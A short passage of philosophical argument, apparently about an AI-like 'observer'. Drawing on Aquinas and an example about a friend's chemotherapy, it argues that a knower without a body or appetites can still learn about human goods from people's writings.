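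People learn about goods by living in a body, and both groups of Thomists can agree with the Vatican on this. But that doesn't show that living in a body is the only way to learn about them. A man who has never been seriously ill can learn from a friend's account of chemotherapy that a patient may want company more than conversation. He won't know what the treatment felt like, but he can still understand that her health is worth protecting, and sit with her quietly the next time.

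Aquinas held that God knows what is good for every creature, although the divine nature has no body and no appetites like hunger. On this view, inclinations can't be necessary for all knowledge of human goods, even if people ordinarily need them to come to know those goods. But Aquinas thought that God knows human beings as their maker, much as the inventor of an instrument knows what it measures. The observer did not make human beings and has no design to consult, so it has to work out what completes them from the writings of people who had the inclinations it lacks.
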